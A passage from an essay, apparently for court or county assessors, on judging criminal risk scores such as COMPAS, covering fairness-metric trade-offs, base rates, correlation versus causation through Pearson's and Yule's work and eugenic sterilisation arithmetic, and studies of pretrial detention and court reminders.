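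A century later, the same ambiguity split opinion about COMPAS, the tool in the Loomis case. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai recount that a 2016 analysis by the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. ProPublica grouped defendants by outcome and then checked how they had been labelled, which is how a false positive rate is calculated.

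The developer, Northpointe, replied that a score meant much the same for both groups, because Black and white defendants with the same label later reoffended at similar rates. This defence relies on calibration and positive predictive value. Both sides used the same records and could both be right.

### Why the two measures clash

The clash follows from arithmetic. The derivation uses the base rate *p*, the positive predictive value *PPV*, the false positive rate *FPR*, and the false negative rate *FNR*, which is the share of people with the event whom the tool misses.

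1. Of N people, pN have the event. The tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them.
2. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags. For every correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false ones, so the number of false flags is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV.
3. The false positive rate divides the false flags by the (1 − p)N people who don't have the event.

The N cancels, which leaves:

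FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only the base rate can differ on the right side of the equation. The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher false positive rate. The only exceptions are tools whose flags are all correct or all wrong.

Suppose that the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.4 in both groups, but the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3.

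| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Rearrested and labelled high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Not rearrested but labelled high risk | 200 | 120 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A county could bring the first group's false positive rate down to 17 per cent, but another of that group's figures would have to change. If the county kept the PPV at 60 per cent, the tool would miss 74 per cent of the people in that group who are later rearrested, up from 40 per cent. If the tool still missed 40 per cent of them, the PPV would have to rise to 78 per cent, which would require better information than the county has now. "High risk" would then mean a 78 per cent chance of rearrest for the first group and 60 per cent for the other.

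Different base rates don't explain every gap in false positive rates. With base rates of 42 and 40 per cent and the same PPV and FNR, the false positive rates would be 29 and 27 per cent. If a vendor reported 40 and 17 per cent with base rates that close, the base rates would not explain the gap. An assessor can put the vendor's figures into the formula to see how much of the gap the base rates account for.

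These base rates are also *recorded* rates. If police catch one group's offences more often, that difference in detection carries through the formula to the false positive rates, and some people counted as true positives will differ from the false positives only in having been caught.

### What each side's measure can miss

ProPublica's measure is how often the tool wrongly labels people who would have stayed out of trouble, which matters to anyone who might be jailed needlessly. But it can change even if nobody is treated differently. Suppose police begin bringing in another 500 people from the first group for trivial offences, the tool labels all of them low risk, and none is rearrested. The false positive rate falls from 40 to 20 per cent, although the same 200 people are still wrongly labelled. A low false positive rate could therefore result from police arresting too many harmless people.

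A judge needs Northpointe's measure to interpret a label, since a "high" that meant different things for different groups would mislead the court. But a score can be calibrated and still be grossly unfair. A tool that gave everyone their group's average risk, say 50 per cent in the first group and 30 per cent in the second, would be perfectly calibrated. Yet its scores would be based on nothing but group membership, and a county that detained people above 40 per cent would jail the whole first group.

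So ProPublica's figures alone don't prove that COMPAS treats equally risky people differently, and Northpointe's don't show that its burdens are fair. Which error matters more depends on what the court does with the label. A false positive does the defendant almost no harm if "high risk" leads to a text message reminder, but if it leads to jail, the county needs a much better reason for wrongly labelling 40 per cent of the people in one group who would not have been arrested again.

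### When the event is rare

Courts care most about violence, and violent rearrest is much less common than rearrest in general. Suppose 50 of 1,000 released people are rearrested for violence, and a tool flags half of those 50 and 15 per cent of the other 950.

| | Rearrested for violence | Not rearrested for violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 143 | 168 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 807 | 832 |
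| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The tool's AUC is about 0.68, similar to that of tools in use. Of the 168 people it flags, 25 are rearrested for violence and 143 are not, so its positive predictive value is 15 per cent. A judge who detained everyone flagged would jail nearly six people who would not have been rearrested for violence for each person who would have been.

A sales brochure could summarise the same table by saying that the tool classifies 83 per cent of people correctly, and that those it flags are five times as likely to be rearrested for violence as those it doesn't. Both statements are true, but overall accuracy is close to useless here, because rearrest for violence is so rare that a tool that flagged nobody would be right about 95 per cent of people. "Five times as likely" needs the two rates beside it, which are 15 and 3 per cent.

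Better prediction could help, but the improvement would have to be large. If the tool still found 25 of the 50, it could wrongly flag only 25 of the other 950 people, or 2.6 per cent, for half of its flags to be right. That is about a sixth of its present false alarm rate.

A 15 per cent risk might still justify offering the flagged person more support, or having someone review their full file, but it is a poor basis for detention.

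### When two tools disagree about one person

A score is itself a summary of one person's file, and another tool may summarise the same file differently. Greene and colleagues cite *State v. Gordon*, an Iowa case in which the presentence report used two tools to estimate Gordon's risk of another sexual offence. SOTIPS rated him high risk, and STATIC-99R rated him average.

The two results may conflict less than they seem. SOTIPS has three categories and STATIC-99R has five, so "high" on the first could include some people who would score nearer the middle on the second. But a judge who reads only one label would get a very different impression of Gordon from a judge who reads only the other. To compare the tools properly, the court would need the reoffending rate behind each label, for the same offence and over the same period.

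Greene and colleagues call this problem *predictive inconsistency*. Designers have to make many choices, such as which cases to include or where to divide a variable. They could reasonably have chosen differently, and each choice can change someone's score. The shoplifter gets two of his seven points for new arrest because he is 22 and the line is at 23. If the designers had drawn it at 22 and left the other points alone, he would have five points and a score of 4 instead of 5.

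Validation statistics may not show that two tools disagree about individual defendants. Two tools could each label 200 of the same 1,000 defendants high risk and each be right about 80 of them. Their PPV, false positive rate and AUC would then be the same. But if only 120 people were on both lists, the county's choice of tool would decide whether each of the 160 people on only one list was labeled high risk.

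Greene and colleagues propose that designers record the reasonable alternatives at each step, rebuild the score under every combination, and report how much each person's result varies. They don't expect the variation to disappear, because people in a diverse society will disagree about some of the choices. This would be laborious for a complex model but quite easy for a points scale. If the shoplifter's score moved between 4 and 5 while another man's stayed at 5, the judge would have good reason to rely less on the shoplifter's. A stable score could still be wrong, since every version might share the same faulty outcome label.

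### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Critics say that if a county adjusts a score to make its errors more equal, the score will predict less well and more crimes will follow. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote a well-known version of this argument from Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who wrote that meeting the common definitions of fairness means, at least in theory, having to "sacrifice some degree of public safety". The example with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent seems to support this argument, since making the false positive rates equal meant missing far more of the people who were later rearrested.

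Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object to rearrest as a label, and they also reply that this argument rests on the assumption that the existing score is the best available. COMPAS is right about 65 per cent of the time, roughly as often as people with no expertise in criminal justice. They cite Emily Black and colleagues, who report that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models. A county might therefore find one with smaller gaps between groups without losing accuracy.

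They also estimated that COMPAS gave Black defendants scores 12 to 19 per cent higher than others with similar recorded characteristics, and Hispanic defendants scores 5 to 9 per cent higher. They used three methods to make the groups comparable, one of which gives extra weight to kinds of people who are scarce in the data. The agreement between the methods is reassuring, though all three can adjust only for recorded facts.

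Their objection to rearrest is more important, and the earlier example of unequal policing shows what it means for a county's decisions. Police arrested 120 of 1,000 people in one group and 80 of 1,000 in the other. Suppose a county has room to detain 1,000 people. It can detain the whole first group, which has the higher arrest rate, or half of each group, chosen at random.

| | Detain the whole first group | Detain half of each group |
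|---|---|---|
| Detained people who would have been arrested | 120 | 100 |
| Detained people who would have offended, if 400 in each group offend | 400 | 400 |
| Detained people who would have offended, if 600 and 400 offend | 600 | 500 |

Under equal treatment, the county detains 20 fewer people who would have been arrested. We can't tell from the arrest records whether it also stops fewer offenders, because the records would be identical in two different cases. If the groups offend equally and police catch the first more often, detaining half of each group stops just as many offenders. If the first group offends more and police catch both equally, the county misses 100 offenders.

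Making a score fairer may or may not reduce public safety, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai claim only that it can be done without reducing safety in some cases. A vendor who says that an adjustment would endanger the public has to show that the score would become less accurate at predicting crimes and not just arrests, and a reformer who says it would do no harm needs evidence on the same point.

### Ask for the counts

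Nearly every figure in these disputes comes from four counts: flagged people with and without the predicted event, and unflagged people with and without it. An assessor should ask for these counts for each main group, at each cut-off the county might use. The assessor can then take a few minutes to work out any measure the vendor left out and check whether moving the cut-off by one point reverses the result.

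The assessor should also write down which measures will decide the verdict before seeing the results, because critics can pick a convenient summary as easily as vendors can. If there are no real differences, someone who makes 20 independent comparisons has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one with a p-value below 0.05. Pearson and Moul could have protected themselves in the same way by choosing between two categories and seven before they saw the boys' table.

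## Check whether a correlation is being read as a cause

A county can have honest counts, summarise them fairly and still misread them. A score shows which facts go together with later arrests, but not what causes those arrests or what would prevent them. A judge who forgets this may choose a remedy that does nothing. Pearson explained this mistake very clearly when other people made it.

### Brothers in the same school

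In 1903 Pearson gave the Huxley Memorial Lecture in London, on whether people inherit their minds the way they inherit their bodies. According to Papers Past's *Heritage of Intellect*, a newspaper report of the lecture, he drew on some 6,000 forms on which schoolteachers described pairs of brothers, pairs of sisters, and brother-sister pairs. Pearson published the figures in *On the Laws of Inheritance in Man* (1904). These are the correlations for brothers.

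| Physical trait | r | Mental trait | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.52 | Vivacity | 0.47 |
| Eye colour | 0.54 | Assertiveness | 0.53 |
| Hair colour | 0.62 | Introspection | 0.59 |
| Curliness of hair | 0.50 | Popularity | 0.50 |
| Head breadth ÷ length | 0.49 | Conscientiousness | 0.59 |
| Head length | 0.50 | Temper | 0.51 |
| Head breadth | 0.59 | Ability | 0.46 |
| Head height | 0.55 | Handwriting | 0.53 |
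| Average | 0.54 | Average | 0.52 |

The two averages are nearly equal. A boy's home can hardly change the colour of his eyes, so Pearson attributed the physical resemblance to heredity, and he thought an equal mental resemblance must have the same cause. Clayton (2024) quotes him in *The “Correlation” Between Statistics and Eugenics* as being "literally forced" to conclude that people inherit both kinds of trait with the same intensity.

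But brothers also share parents, meals, a street and usually a school. A simple model assumes that they share half of the inherited influences on a trait and all of the influences of home and school. The correlation between them is then half the share of variation due to heredity plus the full share due to home and school, so very different mixtures of the two can produce the same correlation.

| Heredity's share of the variation | Home and school's share | Correlation between brothers |
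|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 40% | 0.50 |
| 0% | 50% | 0.50 |

The match between the mental and physical correlations gives Pearson some support, because it would be a strange coincidence if home and heredity together produced the same figure for minds that heredity alone produces for heads. But the match also depends on how well the teachers measured each trait. Random measurement errors weaken a correlation, and an opinion about a boy's conscientiousness is less reliable than a tape measure. If the ratings were 80 per cent reliable, the true mental correlation would be 0.52 ÷ 0.8, or 0.65. Brothers would then be more alike in mind than in body, and something besides Pearson's heredity would have to explain the difference.

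The errors could also have the opposite effect. A teacher who has already taught the elder brother may expect similar things of the younger. Pearson defended the ratings in a 1907 lecture, reissued as *Scope and Importance to the State of the Science of National Eugenics* (1911), arguing that a teacher compares each child with many others and so comes close to an absolute standard. Davies and Hughes later found that these standards differ between schools. Brothers at the same school are judged by the same standard, so the agreement between 0.54 and 0.52 could be the net result of several effects that nobody had measured. Separating them requires data on people raised outside their biological families, such as adopted children.

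According to the newspaper report, Pearson went straight to policy, telling the audience that education could train intelligence but not create it, and that the nation would have to breed it. His claim about education is a prediction about what would happen if schools improved, and it wouldn't follow from the first row of the table even if that row were correct. Poor eyesight, for example, can be strongly inherited and still be corrected with glasses.

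In the 1907 lecture, he moved easily from correlation to causation. He told his audience that the coefficient starts at zero for independent quantities and rises to one with "their complete causal relationship". But the example at the top of his own list was the correlation of 0.98 between the right and left thigh bones, neither of which causes the other.

Clayton argues that the inventors of correlation deliberately made it easy to mistake for causation. He points out that Pearson rejected the idea of causes as unscientific yet dismissed some correlations as "spurious", which makes sense only if Pearson had causes in mind. Pearson was inconsistent, but the claim that he and the other inventors intended the confusion is probably too strong, because he also gave one of the best early warnings against it.

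In an April 1910 address, *Nature and Nurture*, Pearson warned against reading a correlation as a cause. He asked his audience to suppose that children of alcoholic mothers die more often. Alcoholic mothers, he said, are also more likely to go out to work, and mothers who go out to work tend to have husbands in unhealthy trades, which pay badly because weak and sickly men can do them. The children might be dying from their mothers' drinking, neglect, hunger, overcrowding or a weakness inherited from either parent. Pearson similarly said that nobody knew whether crime came from heredity or from "environment or tradition".

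He was less careful later in the address. According to the Legacies of Eugenics project's *Pearson (1910) Nature and Nurture, the Problem of the Future*, he argued that heredity was overwhelmingly important by comparing an average correlation of about 0.50 to 0.52 between close relatives with the weaker correlations he had found for features of the environment. The comparison was lopsided because the figure for relatives reflects everything they share, including their homes, while each environmental figure covers only one measured feature.

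### The children of drinkers

A few weeks later Pearson's laboratory published a study of the problem he had used as his example. Cain (2026) lists the author as Ethel Elderton, "assisted by" Pearson. Temperance campaigners blamed drink for sickly and backward children, and Elderton and Pearson wanted to see whether drinkers' children were worse off than their neighbours.

They had two sets of records. One came from a survey of a school in a poor part of Edinburgh, for which investigators had visited the children's homes. The other came from Manchester, where a physician had interviewed families with a child in a special school for the "mentally defective". In both cities they compared children whose parents drank with children whose parents did not.

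The Spectator (1910) quotes the eugenics laboratory's conclusions that a father's drinking had "no sensible influence" on his child's health, that a mother's had a small one, and that the child's intelligence showed no marked relation to either parent's drinking. Tuberculosis and epilepsy were slightly rarer in the drinkers' families. More of the drinkers' children had died, especially where the mother drank in bouts, though accidents accounted for much of the difference. The Spectator found the results perplexing but took comfort that heredity evidently didn't count for much.

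Two Cambridge economists objected. Alfred Marshall wrote letters to The Times, and his former pupil John Maynard Keynes reviewed the study for the Royal Statistical Society's journal. They argued mainly that the Edinburgh district was unusually wretched, and that the drinking and sober parents there might differ in more than drink. Pearson (1910), in *Supplement to the Memoir Entitled*, answered both objections at length and angrily.

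Pearson had better facts about the district. Keynes had emphasized that 74 per cent of the Edinburgh families lived in one or two rooms, which seemed shocking in Cambridge but was ordinary for urban Scotland. Pearson had records of nearly 73,000 Glasgow children, including those from better-off areas, and 66 per cent of them lived in one or two rooms. In the poorer schools, the figure was 79 per cent.

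His logic was weaker when he argued that if drink made no marked difference among families in one environment, there was no reason to expect a difference in another. The effect could well vary with income. Drink might do more harm in a poorer family, since five shillings a week is a fifth of an income of 25 shillings but an eighth of 40. Or poverty may already have done so much harm in Edinburgh that drink could add little. A result from one poor district can't rule out either possibility.

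### What equal wages can show

The complaint about the parents was more serious. Marshall suggested that a strong man living in such a district had probably become poor through drink, while a sober man was there because he lacked the "character and physique" to earn a decent living anywhere. If so, the drinkers' children had inherited better constitutions, which could offset the harm done by their fathers' drinking. A study could then find no difference between the two groups of children even though drinking had harmed one of them.

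Pearson looked for evidence of the rival explanation, as a critic of a correlation should want. The average weekly wage was 25s. 6d. where one parent drank and 25s. 5d. where neither did. He then listed the fathers' trades, with the number of drinkers in each, and grouped the trades by pay. Drinkers made up 54 per cent of the men in trades paying under 25s., 51 per cent in the middle group and 59 per cent in trades paying over 30s. Neither the drinkers nor the sober men were concentrated in the low-paid trades.

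The numbers in each trade are so small that a reader can find a trade to support almost any theory. Of the 28 masons and blacksmiths, 22 drank, and this could be used to defend Marshall because those were jobs for strong men. But none of the five gasworkers drank. Marshall's reply was a poor one, given that he had raised the question. Pearson quotes him as saying that the tables had no bearing on any question that interested him.

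Still, the wages prove less than Pearson thought, because he recorded them after the men had started drinking. Marshall's theory that drink had dragged better men down to the level of their sober neighbours predicts equal wages. If drink had cost these men a tenth of their pay, they would otherwise have earned about 28s. 4d., well above the sober men's wages.

Elsewhere in the reply, Pearson accepted that drink did harm of this kind. More of the drinkers had been out of work at some time (19 per cent against 14), and more of their families received charity (56 per cent against 49). He attributed both gaps to drinking. So he said drink had caused the differences between the two groups, but took their similarities as a sign that they had started out equal. The same records can't support both readings without some measurement from before the drinking began. He conceded that the question needed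 measurements of the parents' bodies and minds, which nobody had taken.

The Manchester records had a worse problem. They covered only families with a mentally defective child. Pearson thought this made the drinking and sober families more alike, but it could make them less alike. Suppose there are 1,000 drinking families and 1,000 sober ones, and 100 in each group carry an inherited weakness. A fifth of the families with the weakness have a defective child. Drink causes a twentieth of the other drinking families to have one, and none of the other sober families does. The records would then include 20 sober families, all with the weakness, and 65 drinking families, only 20 of them with it.

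| | Drinking families | Sober families |
|---|---|---|
| With a defective child because of the weakness | 20 | 20 |
| With a defective child because of drink | 45 | 0 |
| In the study | 65 | 20 |
| Share of those in the study with the weakness | 31% | 100% |

In this example drink caused 45 of the 85 cases. But a researcher who examined these children's brothers and sisters might find the sober families in worse health, because all the sober families carry the weakness. Keynes recognized this when he said the study compared "drunken stock with bad subnormal stock". Pearson mocked him for blaming drink in one set of families and bad stock in the other, but Keynes's account was sensible for a sample collected this way.

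Keynes made mistakes of his own. He noted that a quarter of the families of 300 feeble-minded children in Nottingham were alcoholic, and asserted without evidence that the figure for the whole population must be lower. Pearson rightly asked for a comparison group and supplied some rough figures. Visitors in one Lancashire town had classed 16 per cent as notorious drinkers, and visitors in another had called 39 per cent "irregular and indifferent" in their habits. Keynes also reported, on the basis of five boys, that 14-year-old boys in the Edinburgh school weighed 21 pounds less than those in another school.

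Pearson added that even a higher rate of drinking in the Nottingham families would not show that drink was the cause. He wrote that doctors who found alcoholism and insanity together and blamed the alcohol were making the same error, since a general lack of mental balance might lead people to drink. He was right, but in the same passage he declared that feeble-mindedness was hereditary, and that an inherited weakness of will could appear as alcoholism in one relative and mental defect in another. His evidence for inheritance was again that traits ran in families, which is the kind of evidence he had just told Keynes not to trust.

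The theory also undermined his defence of the study. If alcoholism was a sign of inherited weakness, then the drinking parents came from weaker stock than the sober ones, and the two groups had not started out equal after all.

Neither side could have settled the matter with these records. Elderton and Pearson could fairly say they had found no marked association between parents' drinking and the health or intelligence of living schoolchildren, and Pearson insisted they had claimed little more than that. Doctors now know that heavy drinking in pregnancy can damage a child's growth and brain. The survey recorded whether parents drank, mostly years after the birth, so it was poorly suited to detecting this harm. Its lack of a marked correlation could therefore mislead readers about cause as much as a strong correlation could.

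### Yule's footnote

Yule had faced the same difficulty in 1899, when he studied pauperism in England. Local authorities could give the poor relief in their own homes, called out-relief, or make them enter a workhouse. Many reformers thought that generous out-relief created paupers. Yule compared the change in each district's pauperism with the change in its out-relief, allowing for changes in population and in the proportion of old people. In London in the 1870s, pauperism had fallen furthest where authorities had cut out-relief most.

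He explained why he used changes in his textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*. If we say pauperism in a district is "due to" lax administration, he wrote, we presumably mean that pauperism rose as administration became lax, or would fall if administration were stricter. Comparing each district with its own past comes closer to testing that than comparing a strict district with a lax one, since the two may always have differed in other ways.

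Yule's study comes closer to showing a cause, but doesn't show one. A district might have become stricter about granting relief just as its docks were hiring, so the new jobs could explain a fall in pauperism. Paupers were also by definition people on relief, so a district that turned applicants away would have fewer paupers even if just as many people were hungry. In 1899 Yule wrote that part of the change was "due to" out-relief, then added a footnote telling readers to read this as "associated with". He was honest to add it, but a reader who accepts the footnote can't use the study to decide whether to cut out-relief. Freedman, in *From association to causation*, counts the study as an early example of inferring causes from statistical models, and thinks such efforts have been unsuccessful as a whole.

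### What detention does to the people detained

Like Yule's study, a modern points scale shows correlations without showing what causes them. The shoplifter's missed hearing predicts another one whatever made him miss the first, but a court has to know the reason to prevent the next one. Two of his points for risk of a new arrest are for being under 23, which no court can change.

Finding out what a response does requires comparing similar people who received different responses. Comparing the defendants of strict and lenient judges can do this when a rota assigns the cases, because the assignment is then effectively random.

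Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, used this lottery of judges in Philadelphia and Miami. Among defendants whose release depended on which judge they were assigned, release lowered the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points, mainly because fewer of them pleaded guilty. It also raised the chance of having a formal job three to four years later by 9.4 percentage points, compared with an employment rate of about 38 per cent among detained defendants.

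Detention reduced arrests while it lasted, because people in jail had little opportunity to commit new offences in the city. After their cases ended, the people who had been detained were arrested more often, and over the whole period the two effects roughly cancelled out.

*The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2017) used court records from Harris County, Texas, to compare detained and released misdemeanour defendants with similar charges, records and bail amounts. A year and a half after the bail hearing, the detained group had about 30 per cent more new felony charges and 20 per cent more new misdemeanour charges. Matching on recorded facts gives weaker evidence than random assignment to judges, but the study partly made up for this by using the timing of hearings, which affected how easily defendants could raise bail and had little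 to do with how risky they were.

The shoplifter's case is much more like those in Harris County than a felony case would be. His score of 5 means an estimated 40 per cent chance of a new arrest if the judge releases him, but the estimate covers only the time until his case ends. A judge who compares that with the almost zero chance in jail ignores everything that happens after the shoplifter leaves jail, including whether he still has a job.

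### Reminders

Failure to appear is easier to study, because a court can test a cheap remedy on people chosen at random. If it sends text messages to a randomly chosen half of a group, the two halves should be alike in character, transport and everything else, so any difference in attendance must come from the messages or from luck.

*Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) reports a trial of this kind with people summonsed for minor offences in New York City. About 38 per cent of those who got no message missed their hearing, compared with about 30 per cent of those who got messages beforehand, a reduction of roughly a fifth.

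*Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of reminders with 5,709 public defender clients in Santa Clara County, California. Judges issued warrants over missed hearings for 12.1 per cent of clients without reminders and 9.7 per cent of those with them. The share jailed over a missed date was 6.6 per cent without reminders and 5.2 per cent with them. In an older trial in Nebraska, a postcard that mentioned the penalties for not turning up reduced missed hearings from 12.6 to 8.3 per cent.

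At least some of the people whom a score marks as likely to miss court would come if they were reminded. Those people aren't fleeing, since a reminder wouldn't change the mind of someone who had decided to flee. The trials of text reminders don't show how many of the others are fleeing, because people also miss court when their car breaks down or they can't find childcare.

The people with the highest scores may also not be the ones who would benefit most from help. Suppose a county can offer 100 free rides to court. In the highest-scoring group, 50 per cent would miss their hearing without a ride and 45 per cent would miss it with one. In a middle group, a ride reduces the rate from 30 to 20 per cent. Giving the rides to the highest-scoring group would prevent five missed hearings, and giving them to the middle group would prevent ten. A county that went by the score alone would choose the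 highest-scoring group, and only a trial of the rides would show that the middle group benefits more.

### Trait or situation

Calling someone "high risk" makes the risk sound like a fixed trait, such as his height. That may be nearly true of a man who has assaulted strangers in three different towns, both in work and out of it, because his behaviour persisted when his circumstances changed. But someone who is sleeping in a car and has no phone can get the same label and the same score. If he finds a flat next month, his risk may fall while his score stays the same.

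A person's record often reflects both his traits and his circumstances. A forgetful person misses hearings when nobody reminds him and attends when somebody does, so his record reflects both his memory and the court's failure to remind him. Pearson wanted to know what percentage of each social evil was due to nurture, and asked what one would think of a physicist who couldn't divide the position of a plumb line between gravity and the rotation of the earth. Missed hearings can't be divided that way between forgetfulness and the lack of a reminder, because each does harm only when the other is present. It is more useful for a court to ask the narrower question of which changes in this person's circumstances would lower the rate of missed hearings, and by how much.

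The records used to build a score can't show whether a person would have acted differently in other circumstances, because they seldom include the same person in two different situations. The score can also make that question easier to overlook, since a judge who sees only "5 out of 6" can't tell that the number could reflect a hearing missed because of a bus timetable. A report that gave the missed hearing and the reason for it would at least remind the judge to ask whether circumstances were the cause.

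### When an earlier sentence becomes an input

Some of what looks like a lasting trait may result from the court's own decisions. The PSA adds two points for new arrest if a person has served a sentence longer than about two weeks. Suppose the judge detains the shoplifter, and he pleads guilty and receives a jail sentence long enough to qualify. Police arrest him again two years later, when he is 24. He gets one point for his misdemeanour record and two for the jail sentence, and the three points convert to a score of 3. If the first judge had released him and he had ended up with a fine, the same conduct would have given him one point and a score of 2.

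The extra points may still be accurate as a prediction. If he lost his job because he was jailed and became more likely to offend, the points reflect a real increase in risk, which the court helped cause. If jail changed nothing, and he was there mainly because he couldn't pay bail, the points overstate his risk. He gets the same score in either case, and will probably be treated more harshly the second time because he was jailed the first time.

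Using summaries of Philadelphia court dockets, Laufer found some evidence that incarceration increased the chance of a later conviction, even after he allowed for the facts that usually go into a risk score. He argues that small disadvantages can therefore compound over successive decisions about a person. His comparison can't rule out that judges imprisoned people for reasons missing from the dockets, but the result fits the studies of detention in Philadelphia and Texas.

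Detention can also raise a person's later score if the tool asks about employment or housing. Laufer notes that such tools count decisions made by landlords, employers and psychiatrists, and detention can influence those decisions. The 9.4-point drop in employment that Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found would count as a risk factor at the next arrest.

An assessor can check for this problem by having the developer rebuild the score without past sentences. If the new score predicts nearly as well from convictions alone, there is little reason to count past sentences against people. If it predicts much worse, the developer should find out whether the sentences reflect more serious offences or themselves increase the risk.

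### When prediction is enough

Supporters of scores have a good reply to much of this, that some decisions require only a prediction. Laufer describes an argument by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that a person deciding whether to take an umbrella to work needs to know only whether it will rain, not what causes rain. Some court decisions are like this. County officials can use a forecast of how many public defenders they will need next year, or how many people will miss their hearings in March, without any theory of why.

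As with the umbrella, we know one effect of detention without a randomised trial: a man in jail can't shoplift. If detention had no other effect, a judge would need only a good prediction of what the man would do if released.

Prediction is enough when everyone already knows what the action does and a mistake does little harm. A rain forecast is enough for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather and carrying it on a dry day is only a small nuisance. Detention, however, can change whether a defendant pleads guilty, whether he keeps his job and whether police arrest him the following year, and needless detention seriously harms someone who has not been convicted. Text reminders of court dates are so cheap that a county can send them to everybody without using a score.

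A prediction alone is least adequate for sentencing. If a judge adds a year to a sentence because of a high score, the prisoner is kept off the streets for that year, but the extra time could improve or worsen his conduct after release, and the score doesn't measure that effect. The county should therefore go through its release conditions matrix, and any sentencing guidance that uses the score, one box at a time. For each box, it needs evidence that the condition or sentence changes the outcome for people like those who will receive it, which even a good validation study doesn't provide.

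## Check what happens when the score is acted on

Giving judges a risk score can fail to benefit a county even if the score predicts well and the release conditions work. Judges may ignore the score, or follow it mainly for people whose behaviour the decision won't change. The policy of giving judges the score therefore needs its own test. A few lines of algebra were enough to show a similar gap between prediction and policy in eugenicists' plans to sterilise "defectives".

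### The arithmetic of sterilisation

In the 1910s many eugenicists thought that a single recessive gene caused feeble-mindedness. A recessive gene affects only people who inherit two copies, one from each parent, and someone with one copy is an unaffected *carrier*. In *The Kallikak Family*, the American psychologist Henry Goddard worked through the ratios this theory predicts. Two carriers would have, on average, three normal children for every feeble-minded one.

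Knowing which families are at risk isn't enough to predict what sterilisation would achieve. Let q be the frequency of the harmful version of the gene. If people choose partners without regard to the trait, a fraction q² of the population is affected and a fraction 2q(1 − q) are carriers. If the trait affects 1 person in 100, q is 0.1 and 18 per cent of the population are carriers. Now suppose no affected person has children.

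1. The next generation's parents are the (1 − q)² who lack the gene and the 2q(1 − q) who carry it.
2. Carriers pass it on half the time, so its new frequency is q(1 − q) ÷ [(1 − q)² + 2q(1 − q)], which simplifies to q ÷ (1 + q).
3. Repeating this for n generations gives q ÷ (1 + nq).

| Generations | Affected people per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 83 |
| 2 | 69 |
| 10 | 25 |
| 22 | 10 |
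| 90 | 1 |

At 30 years to a generation, it takes about 660 years to reach 1 in 1,000 and 2,700 to reach 1 in 10,000. The decline is slow because affected people hold only a tenth of the copies of the gene at the start, and a hundredth by the end. Carriers hold the rest, and nobody could identify them.

The Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett published figures of this kind in *Eliminating Feeblemindedness* (1917), assuming that a single recessive gene caused the condition and that people chose partners at random. He concluded that stopping affected people from having children would not eliminate it in any reasonable time, though he still thought the goal desirable.

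The statistician R. A. Fisher, who was also a eugenicist, replied to Punnett in *The Elimination of Mental Defect* (1924). According to *R. A. Fisher's comment on Otmar von Verschuer in 1948*, a History Reclaimed essay defending Fisher, he reinterpreted Punnett's numbers. He focused on the top of the table, where the number of affected people falls by 17 per cent in a single generation. He also doubted that people chose partners at random. If affected people tend to have children together, more of the next generation's cases come from affected parents, and the early fall is larger.

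Punnett and Fisher were both right about the model, but the gain Fisher calculated depends heavily on how common the trait is. Punnett later used a figure of 3 per 1,000 for New York State. At that rate, sterilisation would reduce cases in the next generation by only 10 per cent, avoiding one case for about every ten people sterilised. Even that is optimistic, because the formula assumes that affected people would otherwise have had as many children as everyone else.

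In *A Racial Danger*, a 1926 letter to the Spectator, the leading British eugenicist Leonard Darwin responded to the claim that few "defectives" had a feeble-minded parent, so preventing such parenthood would do little good. He called that conclusion erroneous, and his first argument was that the home environment matters. That argument doesn't depend on heredity, and it would apply to any neglectful parent. When defenders of a policy change its purpose after seeing disappointing numbers, they should have to justify the new purpose from the beginning.

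The one-gene model of feeble-mindedness was also wrong. The label covered people with many different conditions, some caused by illness, injury or poor schooling. Pearson's laboratory attacked the model early. *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*, from the Legacies of Eugenics project, recounts that David Heron accused Charles Davenport and his American colleagues of "fallacious methods of reasoning". *Mental Deficiency*, a 1928 newspaper article, cites the geneticist T. H. Morgan's view that claiming a single factor for feeble-mindedness was extravagant.

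Suppose that half of the 100 cases per 10,000 came from one recessive gene and half had nothing to do with heredity. Sterilising all 100 people would reduce the next generation's cases from 100 to about 94, and repeating this every generation would never bring them below 50. By 1948 the eugenic argument had shifted towards traits that depend on many genes, and *Genetics, Medicine, And Practical Eugenics* gives these far more importance than single-gene traits. Punnett's formula doesn't apply to traits that depend on many genes, so anyone proposing to select against them needed a new calculation and new data.

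### What the simulations promised

The best-known estimate of what risk scores could achieve also comes from a model. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, whose figure of 41.9 per cent less jailing came up earlier, trained a program on New York City bail cases. To compare it with judges, they started with people whom lenient judges had released, because they knew the outcomes of those cases. The program picked which of these people to jail until its jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge, and the researchers then compared the results. They estimated that the program could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent if the city jailed as many people as before.

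"Crime" here meant failure to appear, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, which considered only release or detention, not bail amounts. The simulation also let the program make every decision. Its result is a useful estimate of how much better the ranking of defendants could be, but in a county that buys a score, a judge sees the number and still decides.

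### Kentucky and Virginia

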